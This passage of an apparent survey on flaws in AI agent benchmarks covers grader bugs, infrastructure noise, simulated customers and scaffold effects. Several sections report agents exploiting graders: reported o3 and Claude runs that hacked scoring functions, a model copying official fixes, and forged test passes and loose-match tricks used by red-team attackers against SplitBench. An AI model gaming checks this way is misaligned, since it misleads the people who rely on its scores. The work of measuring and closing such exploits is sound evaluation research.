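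KernelBench asks for fast GPU programs, called kernels, and compares each one with a correct program on random inputs. Its main fault is that the inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout, so a kernel that would fail on other layouts can pass without any tampering. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels that an automated system had produced in earlier work and found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. Poorly chosen values can let even a constant pass. For example, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a kernel that returns only zeros will pass every time if the test inputs are all negative.

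Another example is CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. For one kind of database attack, its grader searched the log for a certain command without checking that the command had run. This overstated performance by 32.5 points.

### When is a pass evidence of inflated scores?

A blank reply is a naive constant, which anyone can submit without knowing how the grader works. The reply with an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval is an optimised constant, tuned against a judge. BenchJack's submissions are purpose-built exploits, which it generated after analysing the grading code.

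Of these, only a naive constant answer that passes is direct evidence that ordinary scores are inflated. Ordinary agents return such answers without trying to cheat, for instance when they crash or give up. On OSWorld, an agent that declares every task infeasible passes 30 of the 369 tasks, or 8%. In FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of practical work in the field, a scoring function checks that the last message came from the agent but does not check its content, so any reply gets full credit.

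The size of the inflation depends on how often agents return such outputs. If an agent leaves a share $e$ of the problems blank and the judge accepts blanks at rate $f$, the score rises by $e \times f$. Claude 4 as judge accepts 57.7% of blanks on MATH, so leaving one problem in twenty blank would raise an agent's score by about 3 percentage points.

An optimised constant or an exploit shows that cheating is possible, but not whether it has happened. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) keeps these questions separate when it audits runs, recording whether the agent ignored a shortcut, came across it passively, used it, or engineered its way around the grading. It also records separately whether the score is misleading. A grader that credits an empty file produces a misleading score even though the agent did nothing wrong.

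Some real agents exploit graders. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Buntz adds that the rate reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function, so an average over tasks can hide large differences between them.

Published scores have been affected too. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's history. Without those answers its score would be about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes all four of its agent benchmarks as vulnerable to some degree and points to evidence of cheating on public leaderboards. The models' developers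 removed the leaked project histories before running their own evaluations, and a judge and a manual review then found no significant cheating.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and the commands show its purpose. The model doesn't need to have stated its intention, because models vary widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal. The count excludes eleven borderline cases, such as an agent briefly editing a local build script.

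### Moving the verdict out of the agent's reach

Patching a grader after each exploit works for some benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch the flaws, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched for new ones, the hack rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On the four with sounder designs, three rounds of patching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it fell to zero. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to designs in which the agent and the evaluator share an environment, which patching the code can't change.

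*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) changes the design instead. Its framework, SplitBench, uses privilege separation, a security principle that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. In one task, the agent extends a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". The original test program runs the agent's code, compares the result with "ace" and reports a pass or a fail. Because it runs inside the test program, the agent's code could report a pass itself.

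SplitBench copies the agent's files into a fresh environment, which runs the code and returns only the value it produced. A separate program that the agent's code can't reach holds the expected value, such as "ace", and compares the two. Forging a message that the test passed has no effect, because the code has to return the expected value. Moving the tests to another container without splitting them in this way is less effective. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which the strongest attacker, having read the grading code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks.

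Coding agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Each conversion had to accept the reference solution and reject a submission that changes nothing. Most of the tasks the agents didn't convert needed something like a running service or set a speed target.

The converted tasks can also be used to check how much forgery contributes to ordinary scores. Two agents, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted the tasks normally, and both graders scored the same files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). Of the 18 disagreements, five occurred because the original grader counted crashed tests as passes, twelve because the agent had changed the test files or added tests that didn't compile, and one because of timing.

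If these agents had often forged results, the graders would have disagreed far more often. So forgery probably added little to these two agents' scores, even though forged results easily pass the original graders. The comparison misses other problems, however, because both graders accept answers copied from a public source and wrong work that passes weak tests. Also, 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions still rely on the original test runner's report of whether existing features work.

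The converting agents wrote 429 attacks to test how easily the graders could be exploited. The original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Houlamy and colleagues included a conversion in the study only if it rejected its attacks.

A harder test used Claude Opus 5.5 as the attacker, with the goal of passing without solving the task. When the attacker could read all the grading code but not the expected answers, SplitBench rejected 126 of its 168 completed attempts (75%). When it knew only the general design, SplitBench rejected 117 of 139 (84%). Across both conditions, 64 attempts passed, none through a flaw in SplitBench itself. The model's own safeguards stopped another 53 attempts, and the instructions forbade breaking out of the container, so a less restricted attacker might do better.

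Of the 64 passes, 47 exploited weak tests in the original tasks and 12 used answers that were already public. Three returned the right values without the code that the task asked for, and two came from mistakes in the conversions. One task with a weak test asks for the number of tokens in a dataset. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the output file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. An agent that sends the customer the whole database passes τ-bench tasks in the same way. Privilege separation can't prevent this, because the comparison is too loose. At least 34 of the 180 converted tasks have tests that accept unsolved work, and the task authors would have to tighten each one.

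## Can the evaluation software or the machines change the score?

A score can be wrong even when no agent tampers with the grader. The evaluation harness may read a result at the wrong moment, a machine may run out of memory, or a website that a task depends on may change its layout. These problems aren't visible in a table of scores, and they don't affect all agents equally.

### A grader that overwrites the agent's work

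Each time τ-bench's grader scores a run, it builds the expected database afresh by carrying out the reference solution. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced what happens when a program asks for the score a second time:

1. The agent finishes, and the grader records a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it.
2. The grader resets the database to its starting state and carries out the reference solution there.
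3. It records a fingerprint of the result, compares the two and returns a verdict. The reset has no effect on this first verdict.
4. The grader never restores the agent's database, so the reference solution's changes stay in place.
5. If a program scores the run again after the session, the grader compares the reference solution with itself, and the database check passes.

On that second reading, an agent that changes nothing and says goodbye passes the database check, whatever the task required.

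τ-bench's own software uses the first verdict, so its scores escape this fault. Chen's evaluation harness scored each run separately after the session had ended, so the wrong scores arose in Chen's own set-up. It had collected 4,320 runs of four agents on 30 shop tasks, with six models playing the customer, and 4,194 of them passed the database check.

Chen couldn't regenerate the runs because the model provider doesn't offer fixed model versions, so Chen replayed every recorded tool call against a clean database. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. Database passes fell to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction changed 1,244 runs from pass to fail and none from fail to pass.

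| Agent | Original score | Corrected score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 34 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33 |

After the correction, DeepSeek dropped from first place to third. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.3 points, well within the range of chance, so even the faulty scores didn't show which model was better. It now trails Qwen3.7-Plus by about nine points, outside that range, while the top two Qwen models are too close to rank. The fault turned failures into passes, so agents with more failures could gain more points from it.

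The same function also adds the reference solution's actions to the agent's log, because it runs them through the code that records what the agent does. Chen cites a user's report that 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in Princeton HAL's public archive of runs end with reference actions the agent never took. In 58 records, the agent called no tools, yet the log contains the complete reference sequence. A rule that requires the agent to look up a booking before refusing could pass these runs if it were checked against the log after scoring.

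A fix proposed to τ-bench's maintainers restores the database but not the log, and users have to switch it on. The later τ²-bench avoids the problem by replaying the agent's actions and the reference actions in separate, fresh environments. But a tool whose result depends on the time can return something different when the call is replayed.

### Known answers and planted faults

One way to test a grader is to give it runs for which the right verdict is already known. Chen uses three such known-answer controls:

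- A run that accomplishes nothing must fail. So must a run that tells the customer the required text without making the required changes.
- The reference solution must pass.
- A run that gives a required output in an accepted alternative spelling must pass.

The first control doesn't apply to refusal tasks. The second can't reveal the reset fault, because the reference solution leaves the same database that the grader leaves behind. Chen therefore adds five checks on the grader's side effects. They test whether scoring changes the database or the log, whether a second scoring gives the same result, whether the order of scoring matters, whether a crash leaves the database damaged, and whether the agent's final state survives the end of the session.

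Chen tested these eight checks with fault injection, a software-testing technique that involves planting known faults and counting how many the checks catch. Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of the grader, including one that passes everything and one that ignores the database, and tried each on the shop tasks, the airline tasks and a small artificial domain, making 63 combinations. In six of these, Chen couldn't show that the faulty grader behaved differently from the original. The checks caught 54 of the other 57 and raised no alarm on a repaired grader without planted faults.

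The three misses were the same fault in each domain, a grader that suppresses its own errors. The crash check triggers an error during scoring and examines what happens next. When the grader suppresses that error, the check has nothing to examine and records "not applicable" instead of a failure. An evaluator who counts only failures would overlook the fault.

A follow-up experiment found that τ-bench also accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one, so a reply of 141.64 would pass when the right amount is 41.64. The eight checks missed this because none of them submits a nearly right answer.

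Chen designed both the faults and the checks, so we can't infer from the 54 of 57 faults caught how many unknown faults the checks would find. The full set of checks took only about 11 minutes on the shop tasks and didn't call a model. A simpler set took about 6 minutes but caught 20 fewer faults. Chen couldn't apply the method to a second benchmark, AppWorld, because an outside program can't reconstruct the reference solution's end state from its logs.

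### Memory and processor limits

A coding agent usually works in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how the size of that share affects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that machine errors were ending as many as 6% of its tasks.

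The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's machines enforced that amount as a strict limit and shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard's machines allowed brief overruns. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict ceiling |
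|---|---|---|
| Strict ceiling | 5.8% | n/a |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Increasing resources further reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if every run saved from an error had passed, those runs would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory.

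One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Under a strict memory limit, some language models run out of memory before writing any of the solution because they start by installing large data-science packages. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The limit therefore affects which language model looks better. Anthropic considers it legitimate to test either how well models work with few resources or how well they use ample ones, as long as evaluators report the limits.

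The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

Published set-ups differ. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* gives every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task three hours, 32 processors and 48 GB of memory. Settings like these protect a run from crashes, but they make the score hard to compare with one obtained under each task's own limits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that relaxing both time and memory limits raised single-attempt scores on the same benchmark by 5 to 10 points. Its logs also suggest that some failures occur because tasks running on the same machine share its network connection, which slows downloads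 and leaves the agent less time to work.

### Time limits

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a repaired version of the same benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the failed attempts on it ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with the Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Claude Code, although the scaffolds ran different sets of models.

They then gave the agents up to 32 times the standard time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of Terminus-2's disadvantage was therefore slowness. Even with more time, the smaller open models levelled off well short of a perfect score, and most of the remaining failures were unrelated to the time limit.

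*AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored recorded attempts at reasoning problems under 17 shorter time limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one shorter limit kept 99% of the original accuracy. This is a weak test, since a limit only slightly shorter than the original would pass it, but it suggests that the original limits weren't reducing these agents' accuracy.

Time limits reward speed, which can reasonably count as part of an agent's ability because users don't want to wait. But they also count time the agent spends waiting for the model's servers. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though it didn't measure the effect. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that didn't change the scores. Every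 task now has an eight-hour limit, and leading models rarely or never run out of time.

### Simulated customers

In τ-bench, the language model that plays the customer is also part of the test environment. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the customer's model. Averaged over three runs, the agent passed 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

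They also recruited people to play the customer on 18 of these tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was based on how often the agent had passed it in five runs with a simulated customer. This selection set the average pass rate with simulated customers at 50%, and with participants in the United States it was 45.2%. The differences were larger within levels. With people, the agent passed 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in 60% of simulated runs. Part of this pattern may come from the sorting, because five runs measure difficulty only roughly and some tasks will have landed in the 0% group by chance.

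The average also hides differences between customers. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of conversations and speakers of African American Vernacular English in 39.4%. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulated customers on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Simulated customers tend to give all the details at once and stay polite when the agent makes mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

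Four models trained to imitate users produced lower success rates than the human participants did. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions, not to greater realism. Prompting GPT-5-mini to act more like the human participants made it less like them overall, although some features of its behaviour moved closer to theirs.

Evaluators can test simulated users with planted faults, much as Chen tested the grader. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, created ten faults, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. They applied four existing methods for judging simulated users, and none detected more than six of the ten faults. All four missed a user who favours one agent, even though this fault changed the agents' scores and ranks. Their own method detects all ten, but they designed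 it in response to these gaps, so new faults would be a fairer test.

The customer's language can also affect how often an agent stalls. Chen found that one agent sometimes sent at least five nearly empty replies in a row without calling a tool. When the customer wrote in Chinese instead of English, this stalling rose from 6% to 13% of runs on the shop tasks but fell from 10% to 4% on the airline tasks. Testing only one domain would therefore have misled an evaluator about the other.

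### Graders that err in both directions

Most of the errors so far raise scores, but a changing environment can lower them. OSWorld's Chrome tasks use live websites, and the grader looks for particular HTML elements on their pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites' layouts, addresses and functions had broken 13 of the 46 tasks. This lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the drop implies that the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task. OSWorld has no automatic reference solution. Rerunning one from time to time would have exposed the broken tasks.

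CVE-Bench's grader, by contrast, overstated success on one kind of database attack by 32.5 points because it gave credit for a logged SLEEP command that might never have run. Attackers use SLEEP to make the database pause if a guess is correct, which lets them infer data they can't read directly.

A second CVE-Bench task required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents passed it consistently in trial runs. The agents could reach the server themselves, without attacking the application. Once the benchmark's developers blocked that route, success fell by 10%.

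Terminal-Bench 2.0 had errors of both kinds. Buchanan and colleagues describe repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. In 16 of these, the tests didn't match the instructions. For instance, one test required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions didn't mention this. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since its release. In 8, the machine's limits were too tight. Some tasks had more than one fault.

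Rerunning the reference solution is a good way to find outside changes. The maintainers relied on it because cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks were affected. It is less useful for finding hidden requirements in a test, since the reference solution may happen to meet them. Finding those requires someone to examine valid solutions that the grader rejected.

The repairs raised some scores by as much as 12 points. On five tasks, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the tests began to accept valid solutions they had rejected before. Other repairs made tasks stricter. The overall ranking of the 19 agents barely changed, but individual agents moved by up to three places, and the two weakest lost points. Strong agents had more to gain because most of the repairs were to the hardest tasks.

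Terminal-Bench's version number now shows whether older scores still count after a repair. If the first digit changes, the tasks, tools or resources are different, so evaluators must run the agents again. If the second changes, only the grader is different, so they can regrade the old runs. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

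## How much of the score belongs to the scaffold?

Machine limits and changing websites alter the conditions an agent works under. The scaffold can also do part of the task itself. If it does enough, a leading model, a weak model and a short script can all earn nearly the same score.

### A script that nearly matched two leading models

Zhang and colleagues built the trade-data benchmark ComtradeBench and later audited it in *The Double Measurement Confound*. The agent has to query a simulated data service and collect every matching record, one page at a time. The service is designed to return temporary errors, repeat rows and mix in rows of totals. A good agent retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes the duplicates and totals, and submits the clean records with a short description of them and a log of the run. A program generates the data from a task number and a random seed,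 so the auditors can regenerate the correct answer.

The original scaffold did nearly all of this in ordinary code, and the model only chose which query to run and when to stop paging. As a result, a script with no language model averaged 96.8 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for Claude and Kimi, 93.2 for GPT-5, and 89.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the variation came from one task, in which the service becomes less reliable as the agent makes progress. On a task with several pages of results, Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B earned identical scores on every seed.

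The grader had a separate fault. It awarded points for six qualities, including correctness, but never compared the submitted records with the true ones. To judge correctness, it checked whether the number of rows matched the number the agent had reported. To judge robustness, it looked for a retry in the agent's log. Zhang and colleagues gave it three prepared submissions for a task with 2,345 records:

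| Submission | Original grader | Match with the true records |
|---|---|---|
| No records, with a tidy description and log | 0.648 | 0 |
| 2,345 invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| 2,345 correct records | 0.987 | 1 |

Another test paired correct records with a description that contradicted them, and the score fell by 0.398. An agent could therefore lose more points for a careless description than for making up all the data.

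### Swapping the scaffold and the grader

The audit repaired both parts. A slim scaffold leaves every step to the model, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them. The new grader compares those records with the true ones using the $F_1$ score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of submitted rows that are correct, with duplicates and totals counting as errors, and $R$ is the share of the true records that the agent submitted.

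Seven models then attempted one task, which has 25 records and some duplicates, with both scaffolds and five seeds each. Both graders scored every submission. With the original scaffold, every model got 0.987 from the original grader and a perfect $F_1$ score. With the slim scaffold, the scores were:

| Model | $F_1$ | Original grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
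| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Replacing only the grader does not change the ranking, because with the original scaffold all seven models submitted byte-for-byte identical data. If only the scaffold is replaced, the models' submissions differ, but the original grader scores them incorrectly. It places GPT-5 slightly below Claude Haiku 4.5 although both submitted perfect records, and it gives Llama more than half marks for submissions with no correct records.

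With both repairs, the scores reflect what each model submitted. Four of the seven still tie at 1.000, so this task does little more than separate strong models from weak ones. A larger run, with eight models, five tasks and ten seeds per task, spreads the scores out more. Claude Fable 5 averages 0.974, the next three models fall between 0.92 and 0.94, GPT-4o averages 0.805, and Llama and Qwen get zero. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have averages only 0.006 apart, but GPT-5 scored zero on one run while Haiku never fell below 0.787.

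The original scaffold had been hiding GPT-4o's difficulty in recovering from a wrong page number. The service numbers its pages from 1, but GPT-4o always requested page 0 first. The error message carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault. In 14 of 30 runs, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 and submitted perfect records. In the other 16, it repeated the same request, then gave up and submitted nothing. It removed the duplicates correctly whenever it obtained any rows, so its score on this "duplicates" task depended entirely on whether it corrected the page number.

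### Which decisions does the model make?

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a condition that anyone can check before interpreting a score. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the set of decisions a benchmark claims to test, and $D_{\text{model}}$ the set of decisions the scaffold leaves to the model. The score can support a claim about the model's capability only if

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

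ComtradeBench claimed to test retrying, paging, cleaning and submitting, but its original scaffold handled all four. Developers of such a benchmark can either let the model make these decisions or report the score as a result for the whole system. The audit's "validity card" records whether a score can be attributed to the model or to the whole system.

An evaluation can't distinguish models by a decision they all make the same way, or by one that doesn't affect the score. An intermediate scaffold left the model one choice, whether to retry a failed request or skip the page. In 120 runs, no model skipped. All three models retrieved about 83% of the records, a ceiling set by the simulated service, so a larger sample would not have separated them. Running a few fixed rules first, such as "always retry" and "always skip", is an easy way to detect this problem.

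Fixed rules also helped explain the results of a follow-up experiment in which each agent had a limited number of requests. The models' retrieval rates were 4.6 to 8.7 percentage points lower when faults became more frequent during a run than when faults stayed constant at the same average rate. This drop is not good evidence that the models decide poorly under pressure, because a script that always retries lost 9.6 points, more than any of the models. The script lost that much because the escalating version also cut the request quota partway through. After the cut, retrying was no better or worse than skipping, so no choice at that stage could have helped.

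The grader's flaw affected even an experiment that Zhang and colleagues had registered in advance. With the original grader, GPT-5 scored slightly worse under escalating faults, as they had predicted. When they compared the submitted records with the true ones, the difference disappeared.

### When the slim scaffold becomes a confound

When the scaffold leaves everything to the model, the model also has to type out every record it submits. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records with the intermediate scaffold but submitted an empty set with the slim one. Its score of zero is therefore much better evidence about whether it can copy data into a tool call than about whether it can handle an unreliable service.

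The output limit affected every model that attempted a sixth task, which has 750 records. One record takes about 54 tokens to write, so the full set needs around 40,000. The models could write at most 6,000 or 12,000 tokens, depending on the model, enough for roughly 15% or 30% of the records. Zhang and colleagues left this task out of their averages. They suggest letting models submit only record numbers, or submit in several parts, but haven't tested either.

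The evidence is also narrow. It covers one kind of work on a benchmark that the auditors built themselves, and the four strongest models all score 1.000 on three of the five tasks. The combination of faults seems rare, too, while scaffold effects are much more widespread. The auditors classified the graders of nine benchmarks, partly by running them and partly by reading their code, and found that only ComtradeBench's grader mainly checked the form of a submission. *τ-bench*'s grader, for instance, rejected a run after they corrupted a single database entry.

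### How far scores move on other benchmarks

*τ-bench* comes with four scaffolds, and Zhang and colleagues ran three models with each on the same 15 shop tasks, once per task. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the customer in every run.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
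| Actions only (Act) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Written reasoning before actions (ReAct) | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score changes by 0.267, or four tasks, and the model drops from a tie for first place under Act to last place under ReAct. Some differences between the scaffolds have nothing to do with reasoning. For example, the tool-calling scaffold ends the run if the model writes a malformed tool call, while ReAct lets the run continue.

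With 15 tasks, chance can easily move a score by this much. A second run of Sonnet with tool calling, using an identical set-up, scored 0.867 instead of 0.733, a difference half the size of the widest scaffold gap. None of the gaps between a model's best and worst scaffold was statistically significant. ReAct did worst for all three models, which is better evidence of a real effect than any single gap, but the changes in rank could be noise.

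*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), from the Princeton project that also produced the cleaned airline tasks, offers far more data. It covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. Before this work, only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold.

On the leaderboard, scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper by Zhang and colleagues, quotes two large gaps from the leaderboard's SWE-bench results: with the general scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. The general scaffold was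 cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

A scaffold can also suit one company's models better than another's. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company. In other cases, the scaffold's instructions contradicted the benchmark's. Agents on AssistantBench are supposed to return a blank if they can't find an answer, but the scaffold's instructions were to return some text and set a flag to "false". Some models explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

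### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered in advance the prediction that a strong model would do well in any reasonable scaffold, and tested it in June 2026 on 139 questions from two difficulty levels of GAIA. Five models attempted each question up to three times with each of three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, one that gave the model three roles (planner, actor and rater), and one that had it write a complete plan before using any tools.

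On the easier questions, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the widest gap between its best and worst scaffold, at 23 points, while GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 4. This pattern did not hold on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from the planning scaffolds, with a gap of 28 points.

A software defect interrupted many of Opus's runs with the planning scaffolds. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Some of the gap may also come from the tools, because it is between ReAct, which had a web browser, and a planning scaffold, which had web search and a text editor. Only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds holds the tools constant.

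Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, reached the opposite conclusion about strong models. They ran ten models with seven scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, on 274 office and programming tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

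Calls to nonexistent tools explain part of Qwen's collapse. Logs from a sample of 261 runs with Goose contain 69 such calls, 68 of them for a file-reading tool that OpenCode has and Goose doesn't. Other models opened the files through the command line instead. This fits the idea that a capable model can work around an awkward scaffold. But it doesn't rule out Starace's result, because a capable model may also make better use of an elaborate scaffold's extra structure when the questions are hard.

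Even a strong model can have similar average scores in two scaffolds but differ more in how many tasks it completes. *Harness-Bench* gives partial credit, so an agent can score well without completing a task. GLM-5.3 earned full credit on 22% of tasks with Codex and 36% with OpenCode, although its average scores were less than two points apart.

### Is the scaffold's effect larger than the model's?

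The position paper makes a strong claim about this. It divides the variation in scores into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{scaffold}} + V_{\text{interaction}}$$

$V_{\text{model}}$ measures how much models differ when their scores are averaged over scaffolds, and $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ measures how much scaffolds differ when their scores are averaged over models. $V_{\text{interaction}}$ measures how much a scaffold's effect depends on the model, as when Claude does better with Browser-Use and GPT-5 with SeeAct. The paper argues that for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ and $V_{\text{interaction}}$ together are larger than $V_{\text{model}}$. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, adds a fourth part for variation between repeated runs, because an experiment with only one run per combination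 can't separate that variation from interaction.

Earlier studies seem to disagree about whether the model or the scaffold has the larger effect. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* found a much wider spread between models than between scaffolds, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another analysis with the same result. In the *Harness-Bench* scores, the answer depends strongly on which models are included. Among its eight strongest models, the median gap between the best and worst model in a given scaffold is 5.6 points, and the median gap between the best and worst scaffold for a given model is 6.0. Adding the two weakest models raises the gap between models to 12.6 points but the gap between scaffolds only to 7.0.

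Within the same table, the model can matter more than the scaffold when comparing a leading model with a small one, but the scaffold can matter as much as the model when comparing two leading models.

*Harness-Bench* ran each combination of model and scaffold only once per task, so some of each gap is due to chance. In the same paper, Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using one good scaffold for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by only about 2.6 points and changed the average score by at most 0.14. Avoiding a bad scaffold therefore seems to matter more than finding the best one for each model.

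### Tracing a ten-point gap to its source

One of the position paper's main examples is SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% with the scaffold Scale uses for its leaderboard and 55.4% with Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference is nearly twice the 4.9 points that separated six leading models on the leaderboard.

The paper cites *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The page lists the 45.9% as Scale's own measurement, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. A chart from April by Quesma (2026) marks the 55.4% as self-reported, so the two scores come from different organisations. The chart does not show that the runs had the same time, budget or number of attempts. The 9.5 points are therefore the difference between two whole set-ups, of which the scaffold is one part.

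Scale's leaderboard isn't fully standardised either. According to Morph, its top three entries used a different scaffold from the rest, and the turn limit was 50 for some entries and 250 for others. These settings can matter a lot. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when Scale AI introduced the benchmark, and the leaderboard now lists it at 41.8% with high reasoning effort.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a minimal scaffold and 49.6% with Codex. These scores come from public submissions, which different teams may have made under different conditions, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

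The gap can be much smaller in matched runs. Morph describes a test in which a team at the research institute imec ran two open models on the same 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks with three scaffolds, Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks respectively. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 33 and 32, although the run with Codex cost half as much as the other two. 64 tasks are too few to detect a difference of a few points, but GLM's results show no sign of a ten-point effect.

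### METR's null result

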